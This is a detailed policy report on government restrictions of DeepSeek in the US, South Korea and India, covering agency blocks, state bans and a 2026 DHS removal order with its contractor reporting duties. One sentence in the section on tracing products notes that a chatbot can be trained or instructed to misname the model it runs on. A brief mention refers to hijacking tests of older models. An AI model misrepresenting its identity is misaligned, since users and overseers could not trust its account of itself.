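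Several other agencies kept DeepSeek out without writing a rule about it. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* gives examples:

- The Agriculture Department has blocked DeepSeek since 28 January 2025 together with other public AI sites, using risk levels that Microsoft supplies with its security software. It has recorded one attempt to open DeepSeek since January.
- The Transportation Department blocked it on 30 January but had trouble at first catching all the web addresses the application uses.
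- A former Treasury official said that the department had no need to single out DeepSeek, because its existing controls on IT suppliers would have prevented its use anyway.

The Agriculture and Transportation departments confirmed to FedScoop that they had blocked DeepSeek. The Justice Department declined to comment and several other large agencies did not reply, so outsiders cannot tell how completely the blocks covered the federal government.

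US federal agencies received little central direction on DeepSeek. The Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, part of the White House budget office, had some White House staff ask agencies informally whether anyone was using it. A former White House AI official told FedScoop that nothing significant came of this.

Another former official doubted that a formal ban would add much, since agencies had already restricted DeepSeek and those who did use it may have had good reasons. The official thought Congress would do better to give federal staff AI tools good enough that nobody wants the Chinese ones. Better tools could reduce the temptation to use DeepSeek, but they would not address contractors' products that use its API without the staff knowing.

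### The Energy Department's rule and the universities

The Energy Department blocked DeepSeek as soon as the January release came out, a former official told FedScoop. In March 2025 its chief information officer sent a memo to the other information chiefs across the department. According to a department spokesperson, the memo bars anyone from using DeepSeek or its products on department equipment or on "personal devices used to access any DOE network", and requires staff to report violations to their local security chief. The clause on personal devices goes further than NASA's memo, which covers an employee's own phone only when it carries NASA data or uses a NASA network.

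The memo allows exceptions, with conditions, for AI research at the department's national laboratories. Two laboratories used these exceptions. Bridget Carper, a deputy chief information officer at the department, said the department had let them test DeepSeek's open models against their existing alternatives in "controlled, sanctioned and fully documented" studies. FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs study DeepSeek* reports that the laboratories found some potential benefits and that the department might approve some elements of the technology. Carper did not name the laboratories.

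The Energy Department's rule also affected people outside the department. On 7 August 2025 the University of Idaho restricted DeepSeek across its networks, and Ewart and Nomura (2025) told employees in *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025* that recent guidance from the department required this. They say the guidance prohibits DeepSeek, expressly including downloadable open-weight models, on any equipment that the department owns or paid for and on anything connected to the department's networks "either directly or indirectly".

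The Czech, South Australian and Victorian rules all exempt local models under certain conditions. The Energy Department's guidance, if the university describes it correctly, instead requires researchers to ask for permission to use them. Local models don't send data to China, so that cannot be the reason. The department may distrust the model itself, or may find a single rule for everything called DeepSeek easier to enforce on thousands of machines outside its own buildings. The university's public memo does not explain the choice.

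Idaho then went further than the guidance as its officials described it. It blocked the website and API on all university networks and DeepSeek itself on every computer it manages, and it told employees to delete any copies. Staff with no federal grants therefore lost access because of a condition on physics equipment. The university allows limited exceptions with explicit authorisation.

### The House and the Senate

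On 30 January 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported under the headline "Congress bans staff use of DeepSeek". The report was based on a notice from the chief administrative officer of the House of Representatives, whose office runs the chamber's computers. Report.az's *Axios* (2025) quotes the notice as describing DeepSeek as "under review" and "currently unauthorized for official House use".

Press accounts differed on whether the House notice was a ban or a warning. *House Offices Warned to Not Use DeepSeek* (Richman, 2025) calls it a warning, but the terms it quotes prohibited staff from downloading DeepSeek to House computers, phones or tablets. Any device with DeepSeek installed faced restricted access to House systems until the app was removed. The prohibition was provisional because the office's review was still under way.

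The reason was also unusual. The administrative officer warned that "threat actors" were already using DeepSeek to deliver malicious software. Criminals or spies could exploit a popular product this way wherever DeepSeek kept its servers.

The notice did not apply to the Senate, which separately blocked DeepSeek on its network and mobile devices. Senate chiefs of staff, system administrators and other office managers received a bulletin about the block on Monday 10 February, according to Axios' *DeepSeek banned on Senate devices* (2025). This was eleven days after the first headline, which referred to "Congress" although the notice covered only one chamber. The Senate cited concerns about data, including a claim that DeepSeek keeps the data of everyone who has ever used it, even after they unsubscribe.

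Both texts became public after reporters obtained copies. Mezha.Media's *US Congress bans employees from using DeepSeek* (2025) reported to Ukrainian readers that Congress had passed a law banning federal employees from using DeepSeek. No such law existed, and an administrative officer of the House cannot make rules for the Agriculture Department.

### South Korea's ministries

South Korea had no government-wide order, and agencies were deciding for themselves, Yoo (2025) reported on 6 February 2025 in *DeepSeek blocked by South Korean government ministries over data security concerns*. Early that week, the interior ministry and the National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency, advised central ministries and regional governments not to enter sensitive information into generative AI tools, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Deep Seek Alert' Security Departments Including Foreign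 Affairs, Defense, and Unification Blocked*.

Reports disagree on whether the advice named DeepSeek. Reuters' *South Korean ministries block DeepSeek on security concerns, officials say* (2025) cites officials who described it as a call for caution about services including DeepSeek and ChatGPT. The Korea Times' *Gov't ministries block access to DeepSeek due to security concerns* (2025) says the interior ministry's guidelines did not mention DeepSeek but were widely seen as aimed at it.

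The spy agency also sent agencies an official notice specifically about DeepSeek, accusing the app of collecting personal data "excessively", according to The Edge Malaysia's *South Korean spy agency says DeepSeek 'excessively' collects personal data* (2025). But it only urged them to take precautions. An environment ministry official cited the intelligence authorities' request for caution when explaining the ministry's block to Yonhap (*Environment ministry joins in move to block access to DeepSeek*, 2025). The request probably explains why so many ministries acted within two days without an order.

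South Korea's defence ministry, trade ministry and police were among several bodies that confirmed, on the record or to news agencies, that they had blocked DeepSeek, according to AFP's *韓国省庁・警察、ディープシークへの接続遮断* (2025).

| Body | Position by 6 February 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, industry and energy ministry | Temporary block on all PCs | Ministry, to AFP |
| Defence ministry | Block on work PCs connected to the internet | Ministry briefing, in The Asia Business Daily |
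| Foreign ministry | Block on PCs connected to external networks | Press reports; the ministry would not confirm specific measures to Reuters |
| National Police Agency | Block on official computers | Police statement, in The Korea Times |
| Environment ministry | Block on internet-connected PCs, but not for ChatGPT | Ministry official, to Yonhap |
| Science ministry | Block | The Korea Times |
| Unification ministry | Block planned | The Korea Times |
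| Finance ministry | Block under review, or already in place | The Korea Times and Yonhap differ |
| Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-run company | Block on AI services including DeepSeek | Company, to Reuters |

The gender equality ministry also decided to limit use, and the education ministry sent universities an advisory, according to Seong, Gu and colleagues (2025) in *S. Korea*.

These were mostly blocks on desktop computers. The defence ministry does its military work on an internal network cut off from the internet, so its measure affected only internet-connected PCs. It told reporters that soldiers could still use the app on their phones. Officials elsewhere could also still use DeepSeek on private devices.

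Neither South Korea's presidential office nor its National Assembly had blocked DeepSeek, so a count of bans would treat them alike. The presidential office said its staff had never been able to reach external programs, but computers on the National Assembly's external network could still open DeepSeek.

International coverage treated these notices as a single national measure. Lim (2025), in *South Korea’s government is the latest to block China’s DeepSeek*, grouped them with the measures in Australia and Taiwan, which central governments did issue.

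The trade ministry called its block temporary, and the police said theirs would last until DeepSeek's security had been verified. Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), published in October, mentioned the foreign, trade and defence ministries' blocks without reporting that any had ended. They may well still be in force, but a ministry could lift its block without announcing it.

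The privacy regulator's suspension of new downloads concerned the public's access to the app and DeepSeek's compliance with South Korean privacy law, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. The suspension set no rules for officials.

### India's finance ministry

On 29 January 2025 the Department of Expenditure, part of India's finance ministry, issued a note on AI tools in general, giving ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. According to the text quoted in capage.in's *Finance Ministry directs staff to avoid AI tools like ChatGPT, DeepSeek*, such tools on office computers and devices endanger the confidentiality of government data and documents. The quoted passages do not mention China or foreign servers.

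The department addressed the note to the secretaries of the finance ministry's six departments and asked them to inform all employees, according to A2Z Taxcorp's *Finance Ministry advises against using AI tools like ChatGPT and DeepSeek*. The note does not bind other ministries. It "advised" staff to "strictly" avoid AI tools on office devices, but employees would be unwise to treat advice from the ministry's own leadership as optional.

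The note became public about a week later. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM obtained a copy and reported in *India's Finance Ministry Urges Employees To Avoid AI Tools Like ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025) that the note drew attention on social media the day before Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, visited India. The timing made the note at least as embarrassing for OpenAI as for DeepSeek.

Headlines also overstated the scope of this note. Rediff's *Finance ministry bans ChatGPT, DeepSeek on office devices over data risk* (2025) named the right ministry, but The Pioneer's *Centre prohibits officials using ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025) attributed the rule to "the Centre", the usual Indian term for the national government. If NÚKIB listed India because of this note, the agency counted the rule as action against DeepSeek even though it treats ChatGPT the same way.

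## US state bans and the 2026 federal removal order

US state governors issued bans on DeepSeek that each covered many agencies, while federal agencies dealt with it one at a time. A comparable federal order came a year and a half later.

### The first state bans

On 31 January 2025 Governor Greg Abbott banned DeepSeek from devices issued by the Texas government, along with the social media apps RedNote and Lemon8 and the share-trading apps Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo. Abbott said he banned the six apps because they could let the Chinese Communist Party harvest data and infiltrate the state's critical infrastructure.

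The Tennessee AI Advisory Council's timeline records that Tennessee blocked DeepSeek on 30 January, a day before Texas, which is often called the first state to ban it. The Texas ban was still the first public order by a governor. Other state IT offices may also have blocked DeepSeek without announcing it, as several federal agencies did, so it is unclear which state acted first.

New York followed on 10 February. Governor Kathy Hochul called her measure a "statewide ban" and cited concerns about foreign surveillance and censorship. The ban covers devices and networks that the state's Office of Information Technology Services manages, so a city or county that runs its own computers would need its own rule.

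A day later, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia signed Executive Order 46, which bars state employees from downloading or using the DeepSeek app on state-issued devices. It also bars the app from the state's wireless networks, so employees can't use it on their own phones while connected to the office wifi.

All three governors described DeepSeek as an app. Their announcements leave it unclear whether a state agency could run a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own servers. The South Australian and Victorian rules expressly allow this under certain conditions.

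### Bills in Congress and the intelligence law

In February 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. A Senate bill with the same aim, S. 765, would give the White House budget office 60 days after enactment to write standards requiring executive agencies to remove DeepSeek, according to CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The office would first have to consult the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and two civilian agencies.

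The Senate bill covers the DeepSeek application and any successor developed or provided by DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, or by a company High-Flyer owns. An American firm's product built on a downloaded DeepSeek model would probably fall outside this definition, because High-Flyer does not provide the product. The 2026 removal order, which did not depend on either bill, is much broader on this point.

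Congress passed a law in December 2025 restricting the use of DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies use these systems for classified, intelligence and military work.

ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes what appears to be the same provision. The provision prohibits the DeepSeek application and any successor on these systems and requires the director of national intelligence to develop standards for removing the software. The standards must also cover systems that contractors operate. Agencies can make exceptions for national security and research if they take steps to reduce the risk.

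The restriction applies to national security systems, regardless of who uses them. US law generally excludes routine administrative systems, such as payroll, from that definition, so the provision may not cover every computer in an intelligence agency.

### How the Department of Homeland Security issued its order

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets the government exclude a risky supplier from federal purchasing and remove its products. The process starts with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency group chaired by a senior official from the White House budget office. The council can recommend excluding or removing technology it considers an unacceptable threat, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. Under the Act, the council must notify the supplier and allow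 it 30 days to respond before an order can follow.

A recommendation does not bind agencies, but the homeland security secretary can turn one into an order for civilian agencies. The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence have similar powers over their own areas, which is why the DeepSeek order excludes national security systems and systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, a category of closely held intelligence. The exclusion does not mean DHS declared DeepSeek safe to use on those systems.

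Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 after reviewing the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", Bot Mutiny reports. The order's cover gives 24 July 2026 as the original release date. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) reports that DHS filed a notice about the order on 19 October and that the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published the notice the next day.

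*DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but July has better support, including from *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026). On either date, the order existed for about three months or more before the public could read it.

Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors". Most of his reasons are familiar objections to the hosted service, namely that it stores data in China and is subject to Chinese law. He warned that officials' prompts "could produce actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programmes. He also cited NowSecure's findings on the iPhone app, which were almost a year and a half old by then.

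Mullin's one argument against the downloaded models is that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". CAISI's hijacking tests would support the claim about vulnerabilities, at least for the older models. The malware claim is weaker as it stands, because Mullin only says that malware is possible. The council may have given him stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it from the published order.

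### What agencies must do, and by when

The order requires civilian agencies to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement "effective immediately". The exclusion covers individual contracts, lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies must also immediately remove DeepSeek products already on their systems or seek an exception.

An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing and give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function. It must also describe any other measures that would reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, approves or rejects the request in writing.

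The deadline for these requests is unclear. Bot Mutiny quotes the order as allowing them "within 60 days of the issuance of this order" and notes that DHS did not explain how to count the 60 days against the July date.

| If the 60 days run from | Last day to apply |
|---|---|
| 24 July 2026, the release date on the order | 22 September 2026 |
| 20 October 2026, publication in the Federal Register | 19 December 2026 |

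The more natural reading is that the window to apply closed four weeks before publication. This may not have harmed the agencies if DHS sent them the order in July, as the phrase "original release date" suggests. But a company whose product contains DeepSeek may not have learned of the order in time to ask its government customer to apply. Johnson describes the rule as a duty to apply 60 days in advance, which does not match the quoted wording.

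Mullin also expected removal to take some time, despite the word "immediately". In the meantime, he encouraged agencies to monitor incoming and outgoing network traffic, log activity more closely, tighten controls on data leaving their systems and flag anything unusual. These optional steps would not detect a downloaded model that never contacts DeepSeek's servers.

Unlike the Czech rules, the order does not automatically exempt local deployment, so it may affect the government's own tests of downloaded models at CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories. Both belong to civilian departments, so this work seems to need an exception from CISA unless it takes place on an excluded system.

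### Products built on DeepSeek

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This is the hardest part to apply, because an agency that has never bought anything from DeepSeek may still own such a product. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies these products as a major tracking problem.

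The phrase clearly covers a help-desk tool that sends questions to DeepSeek's API. It very probably also covers a product that runs a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model on an American company's servers, which NowSecure recommended as a safer alternative. Most of Mullin's reasons do not apply to such a product, but it was still developed using DeepSeek's model.

It is less clear how far the clause extends beyond these cases:

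- **Retrained models.** A company can download R1, train it further and sell the result under a new name. The clause probably covers this, since the new model consists largely of DeepSeek's parameters.
- **Models trained on DeepSeek's answers.** Developers can use one model's output to teach another, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek did this itself in January 2025, when it released versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen trained on R1's output. The order covers those as DeepSeek products, but another company's model made the same way is a harder case.
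- **Software written with DeepSeek's help.** A programmer might use DeepSeek to write part of an ordinary payroll system. Read literally, "developed using" could include that system, even though it contains no AI model. DHS is unlikely to have meant this, because none of its stated risks would apply to the finished software unless the code itself were faulty.

Bot Mutiny paraphrases the clause as covering products "built on" DeepSeek implementations, which would exclude the payroll system. The quoted text is broader, so a cautious contractor will have to plan for that wording.

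Tracing these products is difficult because an open-weight model leaves few signs of its origin. A vendor can rename it, and a firm further down the supply chain may have chosen it without telling the vendor. Asking the chatbot which model it runs on is unreliable, since developers can train or instruct it to give another name. An agency mostly has to rely on what its suppliers know and will disclose.

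### What contractors must check and report

A standard federal contract clause introduced in December 2023 bars contractors from supplying products covered by an applicable FASCSA order or using them to perform the contract. A consultancy could therefore break the rule by using a DeepSeek-based tool to draft a report for an agency, even if it never delivered the tool.

Contractors must make a "reasonable inquiry" before they bid. The clause defines this as a search for information the company already has and does not require an audit. That makes compliance manageable for small firms but limits how much DeepSeek use the order can uncover. A contractor could search its records in good faith and still miss DeepSeek in a supplier's software if the supplier never mentioned it.

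During the contract, the company must check the government's contracting website, SAM.gov, for new orders at least every three months. If it finds that it has supplied or used a covered product, it must report this within three business days. Within ten more business days, it must report the steps it has taken. It must also pass these duties on to its subcontractors.

A prohibition in a new SAM.gov order applies to an existing contract only once the agency has modified the contract, but the contractor must still report what it finds. Agencies have been adopting a rewritten version of the procurement rules since 2025, so contractors need to check which clause their contract contains.

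A contractor will need to ask its suppliers which models they use, including any that take over when the main one is unavailable. It should also ask where any retrained model came from. A supplier's assurance that no data goes to China is not enough, because the order covers models that run entirely in the United States.

Yonhap notes that the order does not restrict private companies or individuals outside federal work. A contractor can keep using DeepSeek for commercial customers, but it would have to separate that work from its federal contracts.

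### Reactions and calls for a wider ban

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues". She also promised to protect Chinese companies' rights and interests, according to Bot Mutiny. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* describes the response as angry, but Beijing had used much the same language about the bans of early 2025.

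DeepSeek could challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., but a recent ruling there is discouraging. The court interpreted FASCSA broadly when it upheld the Defense Department's removal of the American AI company Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. That case involved a different department and a very different dispute, so it does not settle how the court would rule on DeepSeek.

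Supporters in Congress want to go further. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the order as a "commonsense AI guardrail". In the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he urged support for his No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems.

Moolenaar's bill addresses a gap in the federal order. Johnson points out that DeepSeek is the only Chinese model the order names, although officials have similar worries about Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. An agency could replace DeepSeek with Qwen without violating the order, even though Mullin's argument about Chinese law applies equally to Alibaba. Johnson also observes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models, which neither the order nor the bill addresses.

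In a joint report on Chinese models published on 20 November 2026, the select committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The committees attribute the models' popularity to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the best available, and concede that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance. A federal ban does not change these advantages, so contractors will still have a commercial reason to choose Chinese models outside their federal work.

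The committees recommend, among other things, finding out which models are running and building an American alternative. The House Select Committee on China's press release *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) shows that much of their concern now lies outside government.

The committee chairmen compare the situation with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers. Small American carriers kept buying their equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The comparison is only partly convincing. A company can often replace an AI model without changing any hardware, which should cost far less than replacing a phone network. But DeepSeek can be harder to find than a Huawei antenna on a mast, because a company may not know that one of its products contains the model.
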